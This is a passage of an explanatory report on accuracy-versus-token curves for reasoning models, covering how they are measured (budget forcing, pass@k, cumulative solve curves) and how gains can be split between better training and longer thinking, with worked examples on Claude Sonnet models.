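# Accuracy-versus-token curves as a measure of progress in reasoning models

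## What is an accuracy-versus-token curve, and how is it measured?

An accuracy-versus-token curve plots the share of benchmark questions a language model answers correctly against the amount of text it generates per question. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a known way of marking them. Researchers draw these curves mainly for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made such models common. A reasoning model usually scores higher when it writes more working, so two published scores may differ only because the testers allowed different amounts of it.

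### Tokens, checkpoints and the logarithmic axis

A token is a unit of text that can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. A language model produces its output one token at a time, so the number of tokens is a convenient rough measure of the computation an answer takes. The working a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, because it breaks a problem into steps. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of model training, that this working can run to thousands of tokens on hard problems.

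Models acquire this habit largely through reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers. A developer starts with a pre-trained model, which has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. The developer then gives the model a question such as "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" and samples several answers. A short program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats over many questions and many passes. For programming tasks, unit tests replace the known answer.

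In its basic form, the method rewards only the result, and the model can write working of any length. Lambert notes that heavy training of this kind often leads to longer responses, and that the extra length goes with higher accuracy. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and test each one. If an early checkpoint scores 30 percent and a late one scores 60, the late one may reason better, write more, or both, and the scores alone don't show which.

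Accuracy here means pass@1, the chance that a single answer from the model is right. Answers vary from run to run, so careful testers draw several per question, take the fraction that are right, and average over the questions. Repeated runs matter a good deal on a small benchmark. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, has 30 questions a year. A model with a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly would score between 40 and 60 percent in only about four out of five single runs.

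Token counts range from hundreds to millions, which is why the horizontal axis is usually logarithmic: equal distances stand for equal factors. The step from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens takes up as much room as the step from 10,000 to 100,000, though the latter adds ten times as many tokens. A straight line on such an axis means that every tenfold increase in tokens buys the same number of percentage points, and that number is the slope. (No line stays straight for ever, since accuracy stops at 100 percent.)

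Slopes on a logarithmic token axis are easy to misjudge by eye. A model that gains 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens needs 100 times the tokens to climb from 20 to 80 percent accuracy. With half that slope, it needs 10,000 times the tokens, though a reader might guess 200.

### Why one score can rank two models either way

Take two invented models. Model A gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and Model B gains 35, but B starts lower.

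| Tokens per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 25% |
| 4,000 | 46% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 60% |

A tester who allows 1,000 tokens correctly reports that model A is better by 15 points, while one who allows 10,000 correctly reports that model B is better by 10. The problem is worse when each model sets its own output length. If A usually writes 10,000 tokens and B only 2,000, the published scores would be 50 percent for A and about 36 percent for B, and readers could not tell from them that B scores higher when both write 10,000 tokens.

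If A and B are an early and a late checkpoint of one training run, the training seems to have lowered accuracy at 1,000 tokens and raised it at 10,000.

The proposal is therefore to compare whole curves instead of single points, measuring the accuracy of each checkpoint, or each model in a series, at many token counts. The later curve may be higher (more accuracy with the same number of tokens), further left (the same accuracy with fewer tokens) or steeper. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that shifting the curve with ten times more RL would bring roughly the same benefit as using three times as many tokens. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which asked evaluators to report capability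 as a function of inference compute, meaning the computation a model uses while it answers.

### Four ways to make a curve

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define the curve formally as

$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\xi}\left[\,U_x\big(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi)\big)\right].$$

$G(B)$ is the average score of the chosen procedure when it is run within a budget $B$ on a randomly chosen question $x$. The scoring rule $U_x$ usually gives the output $\hat{o}_B$ a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and $\xi$ stands for the randomness in the model's answers. The definition doesn't require the curve to rise, and some procedures do worse with more budget.

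By this definition, $G$ also depends on the testing procedure as much as on the model. Hariri and colleagues emphasize this because the prompt, the stopping rule and the method for choosing among several answers all affect the result, so one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can have several curves. Testers use four main procedures.

The most direct method is to cut the chain of thought short and force an answer, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) named budget forcing in *s1*. A reasoning model typically puts its working between an opening and a closing marker. The tester sets a limit of, say, 2,000 tokens. If the chain reaches the limit, the program that runs the model inserts the closing marker, and the model moves on to its answer (*Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025)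 also add the words "Final Answer:" to keep the model from continuing its working after the closing marker. Repeating the test with limits of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens gives the curve.

Budget forcing can also lengthen a reasoning chain. When the model is about to stop, the program appends "Wait" and generation continues. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50 to 57 percent this way. The added tokens extend the curve past the length at which the model would have stopped on its own.

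Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, let the model finish each response before cutting it at 10 percent of its length, 20 percent and so on. They gave each partial response to a second model, the base model on which they had built T1, which wrote an answer from it. This method needs only one full response per question to supply all the points on the curve. But 20 percent of a response may be 400 tokens on an easy question and 4,000 on a hard one, and nobody could set such a limit in advance, because the full length is known only at the end. The measured accuracy also depends on both models, and for the shortest portions, which contain little working, it is mostly the accuracy of the base model. Hou and colleagues also applied a fixed maximum length to several RL checkpoints from a single run, which is much closer to the comparison the proposal calls for.

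A tester can instead ask the model for less thinking, since many models accept a budget or an effort level. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and LLM360's K2-V2 take "low", "medium" or "high" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. The tester runs the whole benchmark once at each level and plots accuracy against the tokens the model used. A model trained with such a setting can keep its answer short from the start, so the result is closer to what a customer would get at that level.

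The drawback is that three levels give only three points, and a level doesn't stand for a fixed number of tokens. "High" may mean 5,000 tokens on one model and 50,000 on another. Lambert notes that developers have documented little about how they train this behaviour, so an outsider can't easily tell whether "medium" still means the same thing after an update. The points should also come from one set of weights. MiniMax released its M1 model as separate checkpoints for thinking budgets of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, so a line between those two points connects two different models.

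For long tasks, in which the model uses tools and may hand in an answer more than once, McFadyen and colleagues record when each attempt first succeeds. They call a single attempt from start to finish a trajectory. Let $s_i$ be the best score that trajectory $i$ ever reaches (1 if any submission is correct, 0 if none is), and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Then

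$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t), \qquad S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 once the trajectory has reached the token count $\kappa_i$, and 0 before that. Its average over all $N$ trajectories is the cumulative solve curve. Suppose three of five attempts at a task succeed, after 40,000, 200,000 and 3 million tokens. The curve is zero until 40,000 tokens, where it rises to 20 percent. It rises to 40 percent at 200,000 tokens and to 60 percent at 3 million, and stays at 60 percent after that.

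McFadyen and colleagues ran five attempts per task in each condition, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens on their five main benchmarks and up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one condition, the model learned after every submission whether it was correct, and the attempt ended with the first fully correct one. In the other, the model received only a neutral acknowledgement.

One long run thus gives the score at every budget below the cap, which avoids a separate run for each budget. This method assumes that the first 200,000 tokens of an attempt with a 10-million-token cap look like an attempt with a 200,000-token cap. A model that could pace itself to a tight limit might score higher than the curve shows.

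A tester can also draw many complete answers to the same question and count all their tokens together. The meaning of the curve then depends on how the tester turns those answers into one result. A majority vote takes the most frequent answer, which helps when the wrong answers are scattered. For example, if 40 percent of the samples are right and no wrong answer exceeds 10 percent, a large enough vote is almost always correct. If instead half the samples agree on the same wrong answer, more votes drive the accuracy on that question towards zero. The tester can also use an automatic scorer to choose the best sample, but more candidates raise the chance that a wrong answer gets a high score. Hariri and colleagues point to earlier work in which accuracy fell as the number of samples rose.

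Many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. With $n$ samples of a question, $c$ of them correct, Ma and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the questions. If 3 of 10 samples are right, pass@1 is 30 percent, pass@2 is 53 and pass@5 is 92. Somebody who already holds the answer key has to pick out the right sample, so pass@k shows what lies within a model's range, which is more than a user without the key would receive.

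McFadyen and colleagues keep the total token budget $B$ fixed and vary the number of attempts $k$, giving each attempt $B/k$ tokens. On average across their models, ten short attempts scored 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, while one long attempt with the same total budget scored 42 percent. Part of the difference arises because ten attempts offer ten chances to be right, so a graph that shows both pass@10 and pass@1 curves should always label them.

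### One set of responses, three curves

A hypothetical example shows how much the procedure matters. A model generates 4,000 tokens for each of five questions, and every 1,000 tokens we check the answer it would give if forced to stop.

| | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Question 3 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
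| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Question 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Cut short, answer forced** | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| **First success, a submission at every mark** | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **First success, submissions only from 3,000** | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Stopping the model early and forcing an answer measures whether its current answer is correct. On question 2, the model finds the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one, so it gets credit at 2,000 tokens but not at 3,000. The cumulative solve curve never falls, because a question still counts as solved if the model later changes a correct submission. If the model submits its current answer at each token limit, this curve ends 20 points higher than the forced-answer curve. But if the model checks its work and submits nothing before 3,000 tokens, the cumulative curve stays at zero until then,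 while forced-answer accuracy has already reached 40 percent.

Gaps like the one on question 2 also affect benchmark results. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the attempts made without feedback, counting only the first or the last submission, which they consider arguably closer to ordinary use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reach a good answer and then abandon it. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, because models there keep a correct answer once they have it.

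### What the horizontal axis counts

Two graphs with an axis labeled "tokens" may count different things. Hou and colleagues plotted some of their curves against the average number of thinking tokens and others against the maximum they allowed. Suppose an old and a new checkpoint both score 60 percent under a cap of 16,000 tokens, but the old one uses 12,000 on average and the new one 6,000, because it stops sooner on easy questions. Their points coincide on a graph against the cap, so only a graph against the average shows that the new checkpoint reaches the same accuracy with half as many tokens.

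An average token count doesn't show how tokens are distributed across questions. A model that spends 5,000 tokens on every question has the same average as one that spends 1,000 on each of nine questions and 41,000 on the tenth. A cap of 8,000 tokens per question wouldn't affect the first model, but it could make the second miss its hardest question.

Agents can use far more total tokens than output tokens. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its earlier work back in each time. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, writes 500 tokens in each, and rereads everything it has written so far. It writes 10,000 tokens and rereads 95,000, for a total of 105,000. A newer model that writes the same 10,000 tokens in 10 calls rereads only 45,000, for a total of 55,000. The curve moves left by a factor of 1.9 if the axis counts total tokens, but doesn't move if it counts only output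 tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues plot their curves in total tokens (input, output and reasoning together) and compare the efficiency of models in output tokens. Both choices are defensible, but the numbers aren't interchangeable. The same paper gives the customary 64,000-token limit for Humanity's Last Exam once as total tokens and elsewhere as output tokens. Limits published in turns or hours, as for the two software benchmarks, are even harder to compare, and McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate token equivalents from their own runs.

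Researchers must also decide whether to count the tokens used by any helper model, such as one that judges the answers. Some selection methods compare every answer with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Hariri and colleagues want such calls counted separately, while McFadyen and colleagues leave out the judge's tokens.

Cost in dollars is the right measure for a buyer, but it is a misleading measure of progress in training because prices change for reasons unrelated to the weights. If a company halves its price per token, its curve moves left by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, so a cost axis that spans a year or more mixes the effects of cheaper computation and better models. Measuring waiting time changes the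 comparison again, because ten samples drawn in parallel use ten times as many tokens as one but take about as long.

Most of these difficulties disappear when comparing successive checkpoints of one model, because each checkpoint splits text into tokens the same way and the tester can fix a single price. The tester must still choose between average and maximum. All of the difficulties apply when comparing models from different companies. Even the token is then a slightly different unit, because each company splits text in its own way.

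### Why cutting a model short can understate it

The low-token end of a curve is especially suspect when the tester produced it by cutting the model's reasoning short. A model that has learned to think for thousands of tokens may spend the first several hundred restating the problem and trying out approaches. If it is forced to answer then, a poor score reflects the timing of the interruption. The same model might have done well with as few tokens if it had aimed for a short answer from the start.

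Ma and colleagues tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing model on R1's output. They ran it in two ways under the same token limits. In the ordinary way, the model thought until it reached the limit and then had to answer. In the other, which they call NoThinking, they filled in the thinking section beforehand with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to writing a solution. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, with about 700 tokens, the model scored 28.9 percent the ordinary way and 51.3 percent with NoThinking. A curve made by cutting off its thinking would therefore place the model 22 points below what it can do at that length.

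The advantage of skipping the thinking section shrinks as the token budget grows. At around 3,500 tokens, ordinary thinking scored higher at pass@1. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored higher even at small budgets, probably because skipping the thinking section saved few tokens there. Smaller models of the same family showed the same pattern as the large one on AIME questions. However, all of these models were trained on R1's output, so the size of the effect in other models is unknown.

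Cutting reasoning chains short distorts comparisons between checkpoints because the error it introduces grows with training. An early checkpoint that usually writes 1,000 tokens loses little accuracy when cut off at 700, but a later one that usually writes 10,000 may lose almost all of its accuracy at the same cutoff. This lowers the left end of the later checkpoint's curve but not the right, which makes the curve steeper. A reader could mistake the steeper curve for a new ability to benefit from long thinking, when part of the change comes from a growing inability to cope with interruption. The simplest safeguard is to test small budgets both by cutting the chain short and by asking for a brief answer, and to plot the higher score.

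## What do upward and leftward shifts mean, and can a gain be split between training and longer thinking?

If a new model's curve lies above an old one's, a tester can report the improvement as higher accuracy at the same number of tokens (an upward shift) or as fewer tokens for the same accuracy (a leftward shift). When the curves are parallel straight lines, both reports give the same information, and a gain from combining a better model with longer thinking splits cleanly into a part from each. Neither is generally true for curves of other shapes.

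### Parallel straight lines

Away from its two ends, a curve is often close to a straight line on a logarithmic token axis:

$$f(t) = a + b\log_{10} t.$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens per question, $b$ is the slope, and $a$ sets the height of the line. Suppose the new model has the same slope but scores $d$ points higher at every length. To find its saving in tokens, ask for the factor $k$ such that the new model with $t/k$ tokens matches the old model with $t$:

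$$a + b\log_{10} t = a + d + b\log_{10}(t/k).$$

Since $\log_{10}(t/k) = \log_{10} t - \log_{10} k$, most of the terms cancel. What remains is $d = b\log_{10} k$, or

$$k = 10^{d/b}.$$

With a slope of 30, an upward shift of 15 points equals a leftward shift by a factor of $10^{0.5}$, about 3.2. This factor is the same at every token count $t$ on the line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same algebra to convert the vertical gap between older and newer models into a reduction in training compute.

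The factor depends heavily on the slope. The same 15-point gain equals a 2-fold saving in tokens on a line with slope 50 and a 32-fold saving on a line with slope 10, so a huge saving may only mean that the old model gained little from extra tokens. If a tester knows only that the slope is between 25 and 35, the saving could be anywhere from 2.7-fold to 4-fold. In one set of estimates, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the yearly saving in training compute at about 4-fold with the slope measured on Meta's Llama 2 models and about 30-fold with the slope from Llama 3.1.

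### Lines with different slopes

If an old model scores 10 percent at 1,000 tokens and 20 percent at 10,000, and a new one scores 20 and 50 percent at the same token counts, their slopes are 10 and 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The upward shift is 10 points at 1,000 tokens and 30 points at 10,000, and the leftward shift varies even more.

| Accuracy | Tokens, old model | Tokens, new model | Leftward factor |
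|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 460 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

(The last row assumes that the old model's line stays straight over another thousandfold increase in tokens, which may not hold.) The lines cross at about 320 tokens, and below that the old model is better. The claim that the new model is ten times as efficient is therefore true only at 20 percent accuracy.

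Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a factor that grows like this in pre-training. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM by how much computation each needs to reach a given prediction error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer at a lenient error threshold and 29 times as much at a stricter one.

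A growing factor can also look like steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a series of ever larger models, all built to the same recipe, gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM but nothing when measured against an ordinary transformer. Token curves have the same problem. Suppose a developer leaves the new model in the table unchanged, but lets it think for 1,000 tokens one year and 10,000 the next. If each year's result is compared with the old model at the accuracy just reached, the saving rises from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, even though the model has not improved.

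### Curves with a floor and a ceiling

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of his essay, takes the straight lines in OpenAI's charts to be presumably the middle of a longer S-curve. One convenient S-curve is

$$f(t) = F + \frac{C-F}{1+(m/t)^{B}}.$$

$F$ is the floor, the accuracy the model approaches with very few tokens, and $C$ is the ceiling. Accuracy is halfway between the two at $m$ tokens, and $B$ sets how steeply it rises. The slope at the halfway point is about $0.58\,B\,(C-F)$ points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the slope of a straight line fitted to the middle of the curve depends on both $B$ and $C-F$.

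The table shows how accuracy changes when training alters one parameter and leaves the other three alone. The old curve has a floor of 10 percent, a ceiling of 90 percent, $m$ = 8,000 and $B$ = 1.

| | 500 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old curve | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| $m$ falls to 2,000 | 26% | 74% | 89% |
| $B$ rises to 2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| $C$ rises to 100% | 15% | 55% | 95% |
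| $F$ rises to 20% | 24% | 55% | 86% |

Lowering $m$ is a pure leftward shift. The new model needs a quarter as many tokens as the old one to reach any accuracy between the floor and the ceiling. The resulting upward shift is 27 points at 4,000 tokens but under 4 points at 128,000, so a tester who looks only at high token counts would conclude that training had achieved very little.

Raising $B$ tilts the curve around its midpoint, so the new model does better above 8,000 tokens and worse below. A leftward factor computed at 70 percent accuracy would not apply at 30 percent.

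A higher accuracy ceiling helps mainly when the model uses many tokens. In the example, the old model needs 1.25 times as many tokens as the new one to reach 50 percent accuracy and 3 times as many to reach 85 percent. No such ratio exists above 90 percent, because the old model never gets there. Epoch AI points to many tasks that models can perform after further RL but could not perform before with any amount of computation at answering time. The improvement on such tasks is real, but it can only be reported vertically, as a gain in accuracy at a fixed number of tokens.

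A higher floor improves accuracy mainly when the model uses few tokens, for instance because the new model can answer more questions without working through them. With enough tokens, the old model reaches nearly the same accuracy.

A leftward factor measured at a single accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To reach about 27 percent accuracy, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The factor is 8.6 at that accuracy, but it could be quite different at 10 or 40 percent.

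Laboratories that test medicines have a rule for when a single horizontal factor can describe the difference between two curves. They compare a sample with a reference preparation by plotting response against the logarithm of the dose and fitting the same four-parameter S-curve. The horizontal factor is the sample's relative potency. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, which concerns a cancer drug, the analysts estimated this factor only if the two curves were parallel, meaning that the ceiling, the climb from floor to ceiling and the steepness all agreed within set bounds.

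*Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, a paper on a vaccine ingredient, provisionally requires the ratio of the two steepness values to lie between 0.67 and 1.50 and the ratio of the two ceilings to lie between 0.50 and 2.00, with a margin for measurement error. A benchmark tester would need much tighter bounds on the ceiling, since precisely measured ceilings of 50 and 90 percent would pass. The tester should still follow the same order, comparing the ceilings and the steepness first and quoting a single factor only if they match.

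### Splitting a gain in two orders

Most published gains come from changing the model and the length of its thinking together. The old model has curve $f_0$ and usual length $t_0$, and the new model has curve $f_1$ and a longer usual length $t_1$. In the example with slopes 10 and 30, the old model scores 10 percent at 1,000 tokens and the new model scores 50 percent at 10,000. How much of the 40-point gain comes from the better model, and how much from the longer thinking?

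| | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 20% | 50% |

One way to answer is to change the model first and the length afterwards. Switching to the new model at 1,000 tokens adds 10 points, and letting it think longer adds 30:

$$f_1(t_1)-f_0(t_0) = \underbrace{[f_1(t_0)-f_0(t_0)]}_{\text{shift: }10} + \underbrace{[f_1(t_1)-f_1(t_0)]}_{\text{longer thinking: }30}.$$

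It is just as legitimate to change the length first. Letting the old model think for 10,000 tokens adds 10 points, and switching models at that length adds 30:

$$f_1(t_1)-f_0(t_0) = \underbrace{[f_0(t_1)-f_0(t_0)]}_{\text{longer thinking: }10} + \underbrace{[f_1(t_1)-f_0(t_1)]}_{\text{shift: }30}.$$

The shift accounts for a quarter of the gain in one calculation and three quarters in the other. Both use exact numbers and both add up to 40. They differ by the interaction term,

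$$I = f_1(t_1)-f_1(t_0)-f_0(t_1)+f_0(t_0),$$

which is 50 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 20 points. These 20 points appear only when the better model and the longer thinking come together. Whichever change comes second gets the credit for them.

For straight lines, the interaction term is $I = (b_1-b_0)\log_{10}(t_1/t_0)$, the difference between the slopes times the number of tenfold steps in length. It is zero when the slopes are equal. Suppose the new model had instead scored 40 percent at 1,000 tokens and 50 at 10,000, parallel to the old one. The shift is then 30 points at either length, longer thinking adds 10 points with either model, and the two orders give the same split. The starting score of 10 and the final score of 50 are the same as before, so those two scores alone don't determine the split.

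Economists have long faced this problem when studying wage gaps. If men earn more than women on average, part of the gap may come from differences in education and experience, and part from differences in what employers pay for the same education and experience. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes a way to split such a gap into three parts, one of which is an explicit interaction term. In the example here, length corresponds to education and the model to the pay scale. Measured from the old model, the gain is 10 for the shift, 10 for longer thinking and 20 for the interaction. Measured from the new model, it is 30 plus 30 minus 20, because each 30 includes the interaction, which would otherwise be counted twice.

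In an extreme case, the interaction could account for the whole gain. If the new model were no better than the old one at 1,000 tokens, and the old model did no better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000, all 40 points would require both the new training and the longer thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a similar extreme for training, in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough computation to use them.

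The interaction can also be negative. If training reduces $m$ from 8,000 to 2,000 on the old S-curve from the table of parameters, the interaction is plus 15 points between 500 and 4,000 tokens, but minus 15 between 4,000 and 32,000, where the new model comes close to its ceiling. In that upper range, switching models alone adds 27 points and thinking longer alone adds 37, but doing both adds only 49. Many of the questions gained by switching models can also be gained by thinking longer. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap in pre-training. Multiplying the savings from individual improvements predicted a combined saving of 21.7 times, but the measured saving was 7.9 times.

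The old model's score at the new length is usually the hardest of the four to obtain. A model that normally stops after 1,000 tokens has to be made to continue to 10,000, for example by appending "Wait", and the score depends on the method used. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* doesn't need this score. It compares a reasoning model with its probable base model at the base model's length, calls that difference the boost from RL, and attributes the rest of the gain to longer thinking. This counts the whole interaction between training and length as part of the gain from longer thinking, though Ord also writes that RL taught the model to use the longer chains productively.

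The label "training" is also a problem in such a split, because RL often lengthens the chain of thought without anyone choosing the new length. If the 10,000-token answers exist only because of the training, then the training caused all 40 points. The split then separates two ways the training raised accuracy, by improving answers of the same length and by making answers longer. This distinction matters because users pay for the extra length on every question.

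### Why a training run's slope is not a curve's slope

Developers often plot each checkpoint once, at the output length it produces by default, and join the points. This training trajectory has the same axes as an accuracy-versus-token curve, but each point comes from a different model.

Let $s$ be the amount of training, $t(s)$ the average length at that stage, and $f(s,t)$ the accuracy of checkpoint $s$ at $t$ tokens. The trajectory is $g(s) = f(s,t(s))$, and by the chain rule

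$$\frac{dg}{ds} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \log_{10} t}\cdot\frac{d\log_{10} t}{ds}.$$

The first term is the upward shift at a fixed length. The second is movement along the curve: the slope of the checkpoint's own curve, times the rate at which the length is growing. Dividing by that rate gives the slope that a reader sees on the graph:

$$\frac{dg}{d\log_{10} t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \log_{10} t} + \frac{\partial f/\partial s}{d\log_{10} t/ds}.$$

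Suppose the average length grows from 2,000 to 20,000 tokens during training. Each checkpoint's own curve rises 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and over the same period training lifts the curve by 15 points. The trajectory across checkpoints therefore climbs 35 points. Letting the final model think for 200,000 tokens would add only 20 more points, even if its curve stays straight. A reader who mistook the trajectory's slope for the slope of that curve would expect another 35.

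The same trajectory, even if perfectly straight, would also appear if the curves had a slope of 35 and training didn't lift them at all, in which case the early checkpoint could have matched the late one by writing more. It would also appear if the curves were flat and training lifted them by 35, in which case the extra tokens didn't improve accuracy. If the length stays constant while accuracy rises, the trajectory is vertical, but that doesn't mean the model gains infinitely from longer thinking.

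Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, plotted such a trajectory for a model trained on competitive programming at ByteDance and found it nearly straight. They call this a regularity of their training setup and use the line's starting point and slope to compare training methods. One of their methods, randomized clipping, made the trajectory steeper. It replaces the fixed limit on answer length with a random one, so correct answers longer than 60,000 tokens lose part of their expected reward.

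The rate at which length grows is in the formula's denominator, so a method that slows this growth makes the trajectory steeper even if the model improves no faster at any fixed length. A penalty on long answers could well have that effect. Zhang and colleagues did get more accuracy from the same average number of tokens, which is useful in itself, but a steeper trajectory doesn't show that any checkpoint's own curve became steeper.

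Comparing finished training runs leaves the same ambiguity. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and average answer length across ten runs with one model, and 0.97 across six runs with another. These correlations can't distinguish between the three explanations the paper gives: longer reasoning might raise accuracy, better training might produce longer reasoning, or one change in the model might cause both.

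### What whole curves settle

Measuring both models at many lengths fills in all four scores that the split requires, and it answers several questions outright.

If the new curve lies above the old one at every length tested, the new model is the better choice at any budget in that range, and the shift is positive in both orders, though the size of the lead can vary. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) compares a new RL method with a standard one on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with caps from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The new method leads at every cap, but by less as the cap rises. Part of its lead at 1,024 tokens is due to the other model losing more accuracy when its reasoning is cut short.

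If the curves cross, the new model's contribution can be positive or negative depending on whether the model or the thinking length is changed first. In the first table in this report, model A scores 40 percent at 1,000 tokens and 50 percent at 10,000, while model B scores 25 and 60 percent. Moving from A at 1,000 tokens to B at 10,000 gains 20 points. Changing the model first lowers accuracy by 15 points, and longer thinking then raises it by 35. Changing the length first raises accuracy by 10 points, and the new model then adds another 10. Giving the new model's share of the gain as a single percentage would therefore be misleading.

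Whole curves also show whether the slope has changed, and therefore how large the interaction is. Measuring the interaction takes more data than measuring a shift because it combines four measured scores. If the errors in those scores are independent and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the interaction has a standard error of 6 points. A 20-point interaction would be clear with such data, but a 5-point interaction would be hard to distinguish from noise.

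Data can't determine how to divide the interaction between the better model and the longer thinking. A common solution is to average over the two orders in which the changes can be made, which assigns half of the interaction to each. In the main example, each would get 20 points in total. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain that this rule is attractive because it is the only one whose parts always add up to the total, don't depend on the order, are zero for a factor that has no effect, and combine linearly when outcomes are combined. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) both use it to divide past progress between better algorithms and more computation.

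These are good properties for an accounting rule, but nothing about the models makes 20 and 20 the true contributions. Jann lists several other weightings that economists have proposed for wage gaps, each with its own justification. An even split also gives the same result for the main example as for one in which the model and the length each add 20 points on their own, with no interaction.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used for accuracy. Some researchers use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. In log-odds, the shift in the main example accounts for 37 percent of the gain in one order and 63 percent in the other, instead of 25 and 75. An S-curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent becomes a straight line on this scale, so a pure leftward shift has no interaction in log-odds, although it usually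 has one in percentage points. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* repeated its split in log-odds and found the results robust. This check is worth making whenever scores are close to 0 or 100 percent.

Many practical decisions don't require dividing the interaction between training and longer thinking. In the main example, a company limited to 1,000 tokens per question gains 10 points by switching to the new model, while a company that already uses 10,000 gains 30. Someone who has to keep the old model gains 10 points by raising its limit from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. A company that runs the new model at 10,000 tokens would lose 30 points by cutting back to 1,000.

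## How much of the first reasoning models' gain was a shift?

Two analyses from 2025 estimated how much of an early reasoning model's gain came from better training and how much from longer thinking. Both compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, attributed roughly half the gain to better training and half to longer thinking. Ord used the same test data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* and attributed between 63 and 92 percent of the gain to longer thinking, depending on the benchmark.

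Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a convenient subject because the same weights can answer with or without a thinking stage. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) explains that users can also cap the thinking at any number of tokens. Epoch AI had tested the model with thinking off and with three budgets between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, which gave several points on one model's curve.

### Reading the gap off a trend line

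Ord plotted accuracy against output tokens on a logarithmic axis, and the points for 3.7 Sonnet fell close to a straight line. The single point for 3.5 Sonnet lay a little below that line. He took the vertical distance between the point and the line as the gain from RL at a fixed length, which is an upward shift. He counted the remaining rise in accuracy, along the line to 3.7 Sonnet's longest answers, as the gain from longer thinking.

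| Benchmark | Upward shift | Longer thinking | Total gain | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 34 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 24 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 49 points | 92% |

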